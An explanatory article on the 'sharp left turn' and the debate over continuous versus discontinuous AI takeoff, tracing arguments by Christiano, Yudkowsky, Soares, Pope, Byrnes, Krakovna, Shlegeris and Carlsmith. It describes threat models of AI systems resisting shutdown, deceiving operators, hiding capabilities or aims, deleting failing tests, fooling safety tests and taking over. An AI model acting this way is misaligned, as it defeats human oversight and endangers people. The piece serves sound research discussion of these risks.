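# The sharp left turn and the debate over continuous versus discontinuous AI takeoff

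## The takeoff dispute and the claim of a sharp left turn, 2018–2022

The sharp left turn is a predicted point in AI development at which a system's capabilities would generalize far beyond the situations it met in training, while its alignment (how far it pursues what its developers intend and accepts their correction) would not. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, described it under that name in a 2022 essay, *A central AI alignment problem*. Critics, most prominently Paul Christiano, argue that AI improves gradually. If they are right, developers will first see each kind of failure in a system too weak to do great harm, and can fix it before they build a stronger one.

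The disagreement grew out of an older one about takeoff, the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), traces the older dispute to a 2008 debate between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, with decades of piecemeal invention, while Yudkowsky expected the whole passage to take between a few hours and a few years. Christiano, an alignment researcher, took over the gradual side in 2018 with an essay called *Takeoff Speeds*, though he told Alexander that he still saw about a one in three chance of a fast takeoff.

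### Speed and continuity

People in this debate often say "slow" when they mean "continuous", though a takeoff can be one without the other. Speed is measured in calendar time. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, as AI Impacts summarizes it, calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Continuity concerns the size of the steps. Progress is continuous when each system is only somewhat better than the one before, and discontinuous when a system lands well above the earlier trend with no intermediate systems. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies past technologies for clues about AI, narrows this definition in a remark reproduced in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*. She is concerned with whether one system does much better than its predecessor, so a sudden improvement partway through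 the training of a single system counts only if the finished system ends up far ahead of the last one.

The textbook chapter *Takeoff* accordingly lists speed and continuity as separate factors. A takeoff can be continuous and still very fast. Alexander's later essay *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares such a takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly higher or lower than the point a millimetre away, but the slope is very steep. The essay discusses a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from 20% of human jobs (by economic value) to all of them in about three years, with significantly superhuman systems within a year after that.

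### Christiano's test

*Takeoff Speeds* framed the question in terms of economic growth. Christiano calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. World output currently doubles about every 25 years, so even a slow takeoff would be unprecedented in economic history. On Bostrom's scale, it would probably count as moderate.

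*A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a simple example of how little the test rules out. Suppose AI can substitute perfectly for human work, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The figures below hold human output at 100 and take year 0 as the year when AI output equals it.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
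| −4 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| −3 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| −2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| −1 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 1 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

The first one-year doubling starts in year 0. Total output almost doubles over the previous four years, and even 1% annual growth in human output is enough to complete that doubling. This takeoff is therefore slow by Christiano's test, although AI was producing about a hundredth as much as the whole human economy four years before matching it.

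Christiano expected a slow takeoff because a slightly worse version of a thing is usually easier to build than the thing itself. If many people want it and the worse version is nearly as valuable, somebody will build the worse version first. Before AI that can double the economy in a year, there should be AI that can make it grow by half, and he thought the gap between them would probably be years. The profit motive strengthens the case. If someone could raise the money to train an AI capable of taking over the world, it would be hard to explain why nobody had spent half as much six months earlier on an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and collected the profits.

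Christiano applied the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems speeds up the development of the next. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the transcript of a long online exchange, he argues that before any system could transform itself in a day, an earlier one would have done so in a month. He expected progress to start at the pace of human research and accelerate into an explosion, with AI doubling the productivity of the whole field of AI research, then doubling it again perhaps six months later, and again three months after that.

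The argument assumes that people are already working hard on the thing in question. Christiano used this assumption to explain AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that broke the trend in computer Go. He said progress jumped because a large laboratory had entered a field where individual programmers had been setting the records. He expected so much money to go into AI that such jumps would become rare at the frontier, but he conceded that his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if investment went from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in a single year.

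If Christiano is right, developers will get warnings from testing systems slightly below human level, and governments will have some time to respond. Alexander points out that if takeoff is discontinuous, developers must work out how to align the AI beforehand, without any trial and error.

### Yudkowsky's reply and the nuclear pile

Yudkowsky accepted that powerful AI would have weaker predecessors, and wrote that one can always find them afterwards. But he rejected the inference that a predecessor with 95% of the technology has close to 95%, or even 10%, of the effect. For example, the first nuclear pile was almost critical an hour before it could sustain a chain reaction. Similarly, the prototypes the Wright brothers built before the Flyer were not just slightly slower aeroplanes.

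The pile is his best example because the arithmetic is so simple. Let *k* be the average number of new neutrons to which each neutron in the pile gives rise. One neutron produces *k* neutrons in the next generation, *k*² in the one after, and so on. As long as *k* is below 1, the total is

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1/(1 − *k*).

At *k* = 0.99, each starting neutron yields 100 neutrons in total, and at *k* = 0.999 it yields 1,000. Above *k* = 1, the total grows without limit. At *k* = 1.001, each generation is 0.1% larger than the last, so one neutron becomes about 22,000 after 10,000 generations. Adding a little material to the pile can raise *k* from 0.999 to 1.001, and this small, gradual change turns a reaction that would have died out into one that grows until something stops it.

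Yudkowsky was responding to Christiano's claim that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. He agreed about the order but thought the mediocre stage might last a month, or an hour.

The example shows that smooth inputs can produce a break in outcomes, but it shows less about speed. At *k* = 1.001 the number of neutrons takes almost 700 generations to double. Generations in a pile last a small fraction of a second, so the doubling comes quickly, but if a "generation" were a month of AI research it would take 58 years. The total also climbs steeply on the way to the threshold, from 10 at *k* = 0.9 to 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999, so an operator who knows the formula can see the threshold coming. Nobody has such a formula for AI. This matters for Yudkowsky's case, because a smooth curve is little help to people who do not know which point on it is dangerous.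 Alexander gives the example of an AI that gains one point a year on a language benchmark, yet goes from useless after twenty years to able to take over the world after twenty-one.

Alexander nonetheless doubted that AI research resembles a nuclear pile. He could find no counterpart to the loss of neutrons, so in his view any AI that can keep improving itself is already "critical", and the only remaining question is how long each improvement takes. He also saw research as work done jointly by humans and machines, with the human share shrinking towards nothing, so removing the last thousandth of an hour of human work per breakthrough should not change much.

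The alignment researcher Rohin Shah gave the more general gradualist answer in a comment on the published conversations. He wrote that people should predict a jump where they know of a critical threshold, as with nuclear weapons or reaching orbit, but that such thresholds are rare and, in his view, AI has none. He thought this was the biggest difference between Yudkowsky and Christiano.

The rarity of large technological discontinuities is partly an empirical question. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* describes their base rate as low (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a human's). The group found ten large and robust jumps in 38 historical trends, but the researchers had looked for trends that might contain them. Nuño Sempere, another commenter, tried to correct for that bias and estimated the rate at 24%.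 Shah argued that the figure for AI should be much lower, perhaps 5%. A threshold in AI is possible at either rate, but Yudkowsky needs a specific reason to think that intelligence is unusual to make one the natural assumption.

His reason was that chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that humans have but almost none of the impact. He concluded that a small change in design can unlock a very wide range of abilities. Christiano answered that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, and the argument went on for years. In Ngo and Yudkowsky, another of the 2021 transcripts, Yudkowsky drew the broader lesson that complicated systems tend to have thresholds, and that the history of AI will probably have some too. The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that humans will fill in whatever an AI cannot yet do, which should smooth out its impact. He argued that culture arrived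 so abruptly because early humans had no cleverer species to learn it from. Yudkowsky partly agreed. In his model, early AI would add one ability at a time to a mostly human economy and change little, until an AI could bypass that economy altogether.

For this reason he put little weight on Christiano's growth test. He expected the world economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until everyone died at once. Regulators would hold up the useful products of weaker AI, and designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day helps little when approval takes years. He also described a threshold that depends on the AI's situation rather than its abilities. A system that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators will behave well and wait if it expects them to catch it, but one that is certain it can hide everything has no reason to wait. Its behaviour can therefore change completely even if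 its ability to conceal has grown quite smoothly.

The two views were hard to tell apart by observation, since both allowed for years of steady progress first. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky could not claim that events had vindicated him if he would not say in advance what he expected. They eventually agreed on one bet, about the International Mathematical Olympiad.

### Soares's argument

According to MIRI's index, the last conversation in the series took place in November 2021 and was about why alignment generalizes less readily than capabilities. Soares wrote his essay on the same subject the following year. Only a small part of the essay is about the pace of progress, which had dominated the exchange with Christiano.

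Soares begins by forecasting that some team will eventually have an AI that generalizes well enough to master fields like physics, bioengineering and psychology, to the point where it threatens the world more or less on its own. He says it will probably not need training for its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the Moon without natural selection for rocket engineering. He also predicts that, "in the same stroke", its alignment will prove to have been shallow.

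Soares argues that capabilities would generalize while alignment fails, partly because very different training tasks reward the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. These lessons are logically connected, much as the laws of arithmetic underlie many facts about sharing out apples. He compares general competence to a well that a system will slide into if developers push it far enough in almost any direction.

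In Soares's account, the well draws a system towards competence without determining its goal. He calls the goal a free parameter because good reasoning serves one objective as well as another. He sees no second well of similar strength that would draw the goal towards what the developers want. They may have trained the system to behave as they wish in every situation they could think of, but he sees no reason for the resulting habits to grow into the corresponding goal once the system can think for itself.

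His central comparison is with human evolution. Natural selection shaped our ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of their genes that they and their relatives pass on. It did so by giving them hunger and sexual desire, which worked well while they couldn't reason about genes. Humans now can, but they still don't eat or have sex for the sake of their genes. They invented condoms, and they would fight anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment of good food. The essay uses evolution as the one known case of a training process producing general intelligence, and in that case the intelligence did not adopt the aim of the process. The analogy has since drawn heavy criticism.

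So far the argument shows only that the system would be indifferent to its developers' wishes. Soares finally argues that greater ability works against earlier safety training. A system that plans well will notice that it can achieve almost nothing once its operators switch it off, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown whatever its goal. A trained reflex to accept shutdown interferes with that goal.

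He illustrates this with a fictional team called OpenMind, which trains its AI in video games and simulations and finds it easy to direct with instructions in plain English. The team trains the AI to let certain characters remove it from a game, as practice for being shut down, and to refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft, as practice for having a low impact on its surroundings. The AI also learns to answer moral questions correctly, and OpenMind concludes that alignment was easy. OpenMind had also trained the AI out of convincing itself that bad situations were unlikely, and this lesson carries over after the sharp left turn because it makes for better thinking. But the AI no longer accepts being shut down, and it deceives its operators where that helps.

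Soares has in mind "intelligence that is general enough to be dangerous", of the kind that humans have and chimpanzees lack, and he says explicitly that he does not mean recursive self-improvement. Recursive self-improvement is one way a sharp left turn could happen, but humans far surpassed other animals without being able to redesign their own minds. His claim therefore differs somewhat from the nuclear pile analogy. His argument would largely stand even if someone showed that AI research contains no runaway feedback loop.

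Most of the argument would also hold if progress were continuous. The shared lessons of training, the open goal and the missing pull towards the developers' wishes are claims about how minds work, and they would be just as true or false if general competence took thirty years to arrive. The incentive to resist shutdown depends on how capable a system is, not on how fast it improves. The opening forecast does depend on suddenness, because capabilities leap and alignment fails at the same time. OpenMind therefore loses the chance of iterative correction, which means finding failures in current systems and fixing them before building stronger ones. If progress were more gradual, the team might at some stage have an AI with enough foresight to object to being switched off but too little skill to hide its objection. It is less certain that the team would learn the right lesson from that AI, given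 what Yudkowsky had said about concealment.

Soares defends the claim of suddenness least. He raises the objection that before a small team builds an AI that can overrun the world, a government or some other large actor will surely have a slightly worse one. He answers that natural selection also worked continuously, yet it produced humans, who sharply changed the trends in airspeed, altitude and carrying capacity. He lists the usual replies, including that humans may owe their lead to culture, but does not pursue the debate further.

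He acknowledges that his view is hard to test. He does not count AI systems' good answers to moral questions as evidence against it, because he expects systems to do well on such measures right up to the turn. A technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so could seeing AI pass certain levels of capability without incident, though he could not say in advance which levels. Grace (2018) had reached a related conclusion in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, which appeared on the same day as *Takeoff Speeds*. She wrote that AI could take over the world without a step change in anything, although she thought this less likely.

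## Christiano's objections and the argument over human evolution, 2022–2025

In June 2022 Christiano published *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his fullest reply to the pessimists. He was answering Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of 43 reasons why building AGI would by default kill everyone. The reply is also relevant to Soares's essay, which elaborates a claim from Yudkowsky's list that capabilities generalize further than alignment. Christiano gives 19 points of agreement and 27 of disagreement, and warns that he states most of the disagreements without argument.

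### What Christiano concedes

Christiano concedes a lot for a gradualist. He expects the world to become unrecognizable within years, rather than decades, of AI first having a large impact, and sees a real chance that it will take only months (agreement 8). He thinks an AI takeover could well be an abrupt coup that leaves people little opportunity to resist (agreement 7). He also expects no strong technical hurdle around human level, so AI could go from doing a tiny part of the world's intellectual work to doing most of it within a few years (agreement 10).

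Agreement 9 is the most awkward for his own side. Engineers usually learn from failures they cannot ignore, but companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment. Commercial failure will therefore not force anyone to solve it until it is too late, and people will have to rely on careful reasoning for some of the biggest questions instead.

Christiano seems to have since moved further toward expecting a fast takeoff. He had told Alexander that the chance of one was about one in three. In 2026 a blogger who writes as "lc" revisited the exchange in *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, and a commenter reported a recent conversation in which Christiano put the chance of a slow takeoff, by his own four-year doubling test, at 40%. The report is second-hand, and even if it is accurate, it concerns the speed of takeoff rather than its continuity, which is the subject of his objections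 to Yudkowsky's sharp capability gains.

### Objections to suddenness

Yudkowsky often describes an AI that builds nanotechnology and overpowers humanity all at once. Christiano replies (disagreement 2) that this would happen if someone were magically handed an extraordinarily powerful AI, but that in reality weaker systems will come first. He argues that by the time such a powerful AI exists, the weaker systems will either have killed everyone in more boring ways or have radically advanced human research. His reply disputes how sudden the takeover would be but still allows for human extinction. A commenter added that the system just before the dangerous one may look no more alarming than any other new release.

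Christiano thinks training works against an AI that hides its abilities and waits (disagreement 3). Developers constantly train AI systems to do impressive things, and gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model towards whatever scores better, will weed out systems that hold back. He therefore expects developers to see an AI do something slightly less impressive before one can design nanotechnology.

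This argument is good for tasks that developers train for and can score. It is weaker elsewhere, because an AI could do its best at programming and still fail on purpose in a field where developers have little data. It also concerns hidden abilities, whereas Yudkowsky worried at least as much about hidden aims. Christiano accepts (agreement 15) that beyond some level of capability, AIs with very different motives would all do well in training, because good scores preserve their influence, so developers might see every step in a system's abilities and still be wrong about its aims.

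Disagreement 4 restates Christiano's view that AI will get better at improving itself only gradually, with no threshold at "smart enough to improve itself". One critic, a theorist, took his smooth curves and still got a sharp bend out of them. Christiano had modelled AI progress as a hyperbola, the curve that results when the rate of improvement is proportional to the square of the current level:

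d*x*/d*t* = *ax*²

Such a curve is smooth but goes to infinity at a finite date. He had also argued that a new approach usually starts out worse than the old one, so progress doesn't jump when the new one overtakes it. The critic combined the two ideas. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ordinary AI help with research follows *x* = 1/(1 − *t*/20), with *t* in years, while an approach designed for self-improvement follows *x* = 0.5/(1 − *t*/10). The new approach starts at half the level of the old one and catches up after six years and eight months, at *x* = 1.5.

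| At the crossing | Level | Growth per year | Time until the curve goes to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old approach | 1.5 | 7.5% | 13.3 years |
| New approach | 1.5 | 30% | 3.3 years |

The best system's level never jumps, so progress is continuous, but its growth rate quadruples overnight. Only someone who measured the runner-up as well as the leading approach would get any warning. The critic argued from theoretical models that such a runner-up exists, so the example shows only that continuous progress can still change pace suddenly.

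Disagreement 9 is the objection most relevant to Soares. Soares's fictional OpenMind trains a weak system to behave and then has to hope that the behaviour survives a leap in intelligence. Christiano sees no foreseeable way of building AI that would require such a transfer, since developers can keep training as intelligence gradually rises. lc makes the same point with OpenAI's models, arguing that alignment methods need to carry over from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and then to the next model, rather than from GPT-3 to GPT-5.4.

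On this view, too, the change is not sudden, and lc judged in 2026 that the sharp gain Yudkowsky predicted had not arrived, even though developers were already using AI heavily in AI research. A commenter objected that risk need not rise in proportion to capability. It could stay near zero through many releases and then climb steeply when one more ordinary release produces the first model able to fool its safety tests.

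### Objections that would survive a sudden leap

Two of Christiano's objections would still partly apply even if AI capabilities jumped overnight. Disagreement 1 concerns the first critical try, which is the first time anyone runs an AI able to take over. Nobody could correct an alignment failure after that. Christiano agrees that developers must get this try right, but he says Yudkowsky often slides from this to claiming that they can learn nothing from earlier experiments and failures. Researchers already had toy models of alignment failures, standards they could not yet meet for understanding a model's internals, and open theoretical questions. He thinks the lack of pressure to solve alignment makes the institutional problem vastly harder but affects the scientific problem much less.

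Whether this helps depends on how well the lessons carry over. OpenMind also ran many experiments, and they misled it. Christiano partly answers this in disagreement 16, which concerns AIs that change their behaviour to look aligned. That failure can hide all the others, but researchers can study it in advance, and if they solve it they can study the rest. Another commenter hoped that AI systems would try to deceive people before they were good at it. A less hopeful reader thought that even perfect use of earlier experiments would prevent only the embarrassing failures, leaving some that nobody could have prepared for. The argument over the first critical try resumed in 2025.

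In disagreement 7, Christiano expects that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it will also greatly speed up alignment work, so rapid self-improvement need not leave developers unprepared for dangerous systems. If both kinds of research go ten times faster, a system that would have taken a year to develop arrives in about five weeks, but a year's worth of alignment work still gets done in that time. Passing laws and negotiating treaties would not speed up in the same way.

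AI may not speed up capabilities and alignment research equally, however. It is easier to score an AI on whether it made a program faster than on whether it made another AI trustworthy. Readers of lc's reappraisal were still arguing about this in 2026. One said that developers train AI for work that is profitable and easy to check, and that AI remains poor at the conceptual work alignment needs. Another thought automated safety research had already produced stronger published results than automated capabilities research. Christiano had never claimed that AI help would eliminate the problem. He had made a stronger statement, that AI would make human contributions to alignment obsolete well before it needed a superhuman understanding of the world, but he withdrew it after Rohin Shah called that a high bar.

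Shah otherwise agreed with almost the whole post. Two of his reservations were about evolution: he was unsure what to make of Yudkowsky's comparison with primates or the one Christiano offered instead. Another commenter was not reassured by the continuity arguments. He expected dangerous AI to come from a line of research closer to the workings of the brain. He thought this approach might take a couple of years to go from dominating the field to threatening the world, or no time at all if one team fixed the approach's problems before others paid attention.

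### Breeding instead of natural selection

Yudkowsky's expectation of sharp gains rests partly on the primate comparison, which Christiano thinks he applies poorly (disagreement 10). Soares had used the same history to answer gradualists, arguing that natural selection was gradual, yet humans sharply changed the trend in airspeed. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks smooth inputs guarantee smooth outputs. But people had roughly modern brains for about 100,000 years before they built aircraft. If a change in the brain made flight possible, something else must explain why flight took so long to arrive and then advanced so quickly.

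In disagreement 18, which is about alignment rather than speed, Christiano argues that animal breeding is a closer comparison to AI training than natural selection is, because developers can shape training deliberately. If humans had been bred for friendliness and corrigibility (the willingness to accept correction), he thinks they would quite likely have both qualities across the whole present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the breeding programme carefully, he thinks it might break down only at a level far beyond current human abilities.

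The breeding comparison removes one weakness of Soares's example, because a breeder could notice something like the invention of condoms and change methods, which natural selection could not do. But breeders can select only on what they can see, and intelligent animals that knew the criteria could learn to fake friendliness. Breeders also have an advantage over AI developers, because friendly humans already exist and an aligned superhuman AI does not. Christiano himself drew only a tentative conclusion and expected the method to fail eventually. He gave a reason to doubt that alignment must fail as it did in evolution, but did not show that deliberate training will succeed.

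### Pope's explanation of the human leap

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023) offers an explanation for the long delay. He points out that in other species nearly everything an animal learns dies with it, and only genes carry information to the next generation. Humans also pass on part of what they learn through culture.

Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, during which evolution makes one. He estimates that even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn outlives them, culture accumulates knowledge about 100,000 times faster than evolution. In his account, brains had been improving smoothly all along, but the improvement mattered little until people could pass on what they learned, after which progress sped up sharply.

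AI developers never had this bottleneck. They put most of their computing power into training one large model on humanity's accumulated writing, whereas evolution runs billions of learning steps, deletes the result and then slightly adjusts the design. Each new model starts from scratch, but computing budgets grow so fast that reusing the old work would gain little. If every model uses ten times as much computing as the last, all its predecessors together used only a ninth as much as it does. Pope also cites Model Agnostic Meta Learning, a method that does have an inner learning process inside an outer one. The inner process used 10 to 40 times more computing than the outer, and later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner process.

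Pope also disputes Soares's use of condoms and ice cream as evidence that a system trained in one environment goes wrong in another. He argues that every human learns afresh from birth, so ancient and modern people are more like two systems trained on different data than one system moved to new surroundings. This weakens the analogy, but adults also adopt inventions that did not exist when they were growing up, and then behave in ways their earlier lives would not have predicted.

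Pope's explanation removes much of the support that human history seemed to give to the idea of a sudden leap. It does not show that AI has no bottleneck of its own, and Pope does not rule out a fast takeoff. AI systems might do AI research, with progress speeding up sharply around the time they contribute more than humans do. They might also gather their own training data, for instance by running and analysing biological experiments much faster than scientists can. He expects either change to be less abrupt than the arrival of human culture, and thinks developers can test both on current systems.

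Pope then considers whether sudden gains would matter. He lists eight alignment techniques, including training on human ratings, and eleven recent advances in capabilities, such as better training schedules and ways to look up stored text. He expects no catastrophic conflict in any of the 88 pairings of a technique with an advance, only problems that ordinary engineering can fix. His main exception is methods for reading a model's internal workings, since a new architecture may need new methods. He also thinks AI that refines its own training data is riskier than AI that improves architectures, because a model gets its values mostly from data.

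Pope proposed that researchers test these expectations by picking pairs at random. Even a good result would teach them little about Soares's case, because most of the eleven advances made familiar systems more efficient or more accurate, while Soares was worried about a system that starts to think for itself.

### Byrnes's reply

In January 2025 Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who also works on neuroscience, considered whether AI had already passed the point where human progress took off. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes (2025) agreed with Pope that natural selection is a poor model of AI training, but thought Pope had explained only how people produce and transmit ideas. Science also needs people to select the ideas that make sense and build on them. Language models were good at absorbing and passing on ideas, but Byrnes thought they still depended on humans to select ideas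 and build on them.

His example is a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them new data. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, could improve at chess in a similar way because a simulator determined who had won. An AI can do the same in mathematics with a proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs. People built most of mathematics without such tools, by judging whether an idea was plausible and fit with what they already knew. They use the same judgment in military strategy or running a business, where no program can check the answers.

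For this reason Byrnes rejects the idea that an AI's progress depends mainly on how much new data it collects. Some scientists learn far more than others from the same number of measurements, because they know which experiment to run and how to interpret the result. An AI with good judgement might also learn a great deal from published papers that nobody has analysed properly.

His claims about what AI lacked describe models at the start of 2025. He wrote that publicly available models did not combine generating, selecting and accumulating ideas to any significant degree. They could notice a mistake during a conversation, but could not permanently correct their own knowledge as a person does. He also wrote that, as far as he knew, AI had not autonomously proved any long-standing mathematical conjecture. That example is now out of date, since AI systems settled several famous conjectures in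 2026. However, mathematics is the field where he expected proof assistants to make up for missing judgement.

The evidence on his broader claim is more mixed. In 2026 lc wrote that developers were spending billions of dollars on training environments for particular tasks, and that models were improving fastest at the skills those environments taught. This suggests that much of the progress still came from people supplying new training. A commenter in the same discussion thought AI research was still limited by human involvement and by models' inability to judge their own work over long periods.

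To replace the evolution analogy, Byrnes invents a demigod called Ev, who designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to spread their genes. She gives them hunger, pain and a liking for sweet food, tests them in Africa, finds that they behave as she hoped, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, their brains are the same, but they have nuclear weapons, contraception, video games and drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. They created this new situation themselves by inventing things Ev had not thought of, without anyone retraining them or moving them to another planet.

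Byrnes uses "sharp left turn" for the point at which AI gains this ability to keep learning on its own, in any field. Like Soares, he distinguishes this from AI that builds better AI, and he also distinguishes it from making models bigger. He shares Soares's worry that as an AI enters new territory, experiments will keep correcting its false beliefs but nothing comparable will correct its goals.

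Optimists such as Beren Millidge argue that alignment should generalize further than capabilities, because people find it easier to know what they want than to achieve it. Byrnes accepts that an AI could learn preferences long before it had the corresponding skills, just as he is firmly against making a super-plague though he has no idea how to make one. But he doubts that those preferences would survive repeated changes in the AI's understanding of the world and its abilities. He also acknowledges a large difference between Ev, who was away for 100,000 years, and real developers, who can watch their systems, inspect them and intervene. He thinks such oversight works well as long as humans supply the judgement, and expects it to become much harder once AI can supply its own.

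None of this requires the change to happen overnight. Byrnes thought a single training run with a better algorithm might cause it, but he bet on a more gradual transition of perhaps a couple of years. His "cynical expectation" was that people would squander that time.

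## Whether a sharp turn can happen while progress stays gradual, 2022–2025

In August 2022, Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma, Ramana Kumar and Mary Phuong of DeepMind divided the idea of a sharp left turn into separate claims. Their analysis supports the point that most of Soares's argument does not require a sudden leap.

### Three claims and an optional jump

The first two claims are Soares's own prediction that an AI's capabilities will generalize far and that alignment techniques that worked on earlier systems will fail during this change. The third claim is that people won't be able to intervene, because they either don't notice in time or notice but make too little progress on alignment.

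The researchers add two optional claims that would increase the danger. Capabilities in different fields might all generalize at the same time, and this might happen abruptly, in a discrete phase transition. Without a phase transition, a sharp left turn could take years, and people might watch it happen and still fail to prevent it.

They suggest that capabilities could generalize far once an AI does much of its learning outside the training process, as humans did when culture began to outpace genetic evolution. The AI might write notes to itself, for example. An AI with a lasting memory could behave well until it had accumulated a critical amount of knowledge. Withholding memory might not help, because what the AI writes affects the world and some of it comes back in later inputs. An AI might also read an explanation of better step-by-step reasoning, and then do a week's thinking with the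 computing power it used to need for a day's thinking.

For the abrupt version, they propose a capability overhang. The AI improves steadily at many skills, but in many fields it cannot fully use them because it lacks one particular skill. Once it gains that skill, the others become much more effective. The missing skill might be situational awareness, meaning that the AI comes to understand what it is and how its developers train and deploy it, and can use this knowledge in its plans. Few-shot prompting is similar in that a few worked examples in the prompt bring out an ability the model already had. Because the model itself doesn't change, alignment methods that work by adjusting it during training cannot intervene.

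But an overhang does not guarantee a jump. Suppose an AI is an excellent programmer but forgets everything after an hour, and its memory then lengthens by an hour each month. Its usefulness on long projects will grow at roughly the pace of its memory. A jump can happen only if the missing piece arrives all at once, as a prompt or a piece of information can. If developers can guess what the missing piece is, they may be able to supply it in a test.

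In a later comment, Krakovna compared the sharp left turn with a broader account of AI risk that she called the "consensus" threat model. In this account, a catastrophe can happen without a sharp left turn. Capabilities must generalize far and people must fail to intervene, but the leap doesn't have to be abrupt or happen in every field at once. Existing alignment techniques only have to fail in some way, not become useless. For instance, tools for reading a model's internal workings might miss its deceptive reasoning. Krakovna expected most such failures to come from something other than a fundamental flaw in the techniques.

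### The dragon and the two thresholds

The question came up again in 2025, when MIRI published *The Problem*, a short statement of its case for the public. It describes human extinction as the default outcome if governments do not halt the development of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and puts the odds "upward of 90%" without an aggressive policy response. One passage claimed that AI far outperforms any human at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon afterwards. Readers objected, and a defender of the article conceded that this claim was exaggerated. Chess programs, for instance, took about 40 years to go from human-comparable to clearly superhuman.

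Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI systems nobody can fully trust, thought the correction affected MIRI's whole argument. He thought the argument left out the years that might decide the outcome. If AIs roughly as good as people at most jobs exist for several years before vastly superhuman ones, everybody will see that AI is a huge deal. Researchers can also put the human-level AIs to work on alignment, study how they go wrong, and use them to guard against stronger systems. Shlegeris still put the chance of an AI takeover at about 35%.

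Yudkowsky replied with the analogy of a city raising a dragon that will one day be strong enough to burn it down. The keepers can gain any amount of experience with the baby dragon, but on the day the adult can defeat the army, that experience has to carry over correctly to an animal they have never handled. It makes no difference whether the dragon matures in a day or a decade. Raising a hundred dragons with different owners and slightly different growth rates doesn't help either, because at some point the hundred together can burn the city.

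Shlegeris agreed that nobody can remove all the risk from this step. But Yudkowsky was claiming that the step would probably fail, and showing that two situations differ doesn't establish that. For example, a machine built in America usually works in Australia, despite the differences between the two places. To show that lessons from weak AIs won't carry over to strong ones, Yudkowsky would have to say which differences matter and why.

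Shlegeris then distinguished two levels of capability that are treated as one in the dragon story: the level at which AIs begin to want to take over and the level at which they could. If AIs begin to want this only well after they could do it, developers will have AIs that are better than people at everything and not plotting against them, and these can help with alignment. If AIs want it well before they could do it, developers can study plotting in AIs too weak to succeed and test remedies. Shlegeris saw no strong reason for the two levels to be close together. Individual humans are clever enough to plot against others, but generally not clever enough to overpower humanity.

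This is a good answer to the claim that gradual progress teaches nothing, but there is still a first critical try, whether AIs want to take over before or after they are able to. If the wish comes after the ability, people are already running AIs that could take over and are relying on them not to want to. If it comes before, the remedies that worked on weak plotters still have to work on strong ones, which another participant in the discussion considered a large gap. Faster progress leaves less time between the two levels, even if they are far apart in capability.

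Yudkowsky also objected to how people behave, pointing out that current models were already deleting tests that their code failed and that no worldwide halt had followed. Shlegeris agreed that companies would probably be far more reckless than his argument required. He disputed only the claim that the problem rules out learning by trial and error. Yudkowsky considered this irrelevant, because discoveries that researchers could make on weaker systems would not save anyone unless researchers actually made them.

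### What a single try implies

The phrase "first critical try" appears in *AGI Ruin*, where Yudkowsky illustrates it with an example from the history of neural networks. For decades, researchers built networks with the sigmoid, a complicated function that transmitted training signals badly through many layers, before they found and adopted max(*x*, 0), which is far simpler and works much better. Yudkowsky fears that alignment also has simple, robust solutions, but that people will still be using the equivalent of sigmoids on the first critical try. He did not claim that alignment would be impossible for human engineers if they had a hundred years.

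Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, examined the idea in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024). He gives the example of drinking from a new bottle of water, which is a critical try with respect to poison because the drinker would learn nothing useful if the water were deadly. Nobody worries about this, because poison is so unlikely. Failure on an only try can therefore be final without being probable. People also sometimes succeed at hard things the first time, as with the Moon landing, by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough to the real ones. Carlsmith argues that the core of the worry is the claim that AI offers no such practice, which needs its own defence.

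Carlsmith also considers whether a single AI could take over, or a coordinating group, or several AIs that seize power without coordinating, either within a short period or over a longer one. He thinks people should try to keep the rest of the world strong enough that no single AI could do it. It is harder to avoid a situation in which a coordinating group could, because the defence against one powerful AI will probably consist largely of other AIs. Time helps most when separate systems go wrong over a long period. If one AI escapes six months before another, people may have dealt with the first before they face the second, but they get no such interval if the AIs wait and act together.

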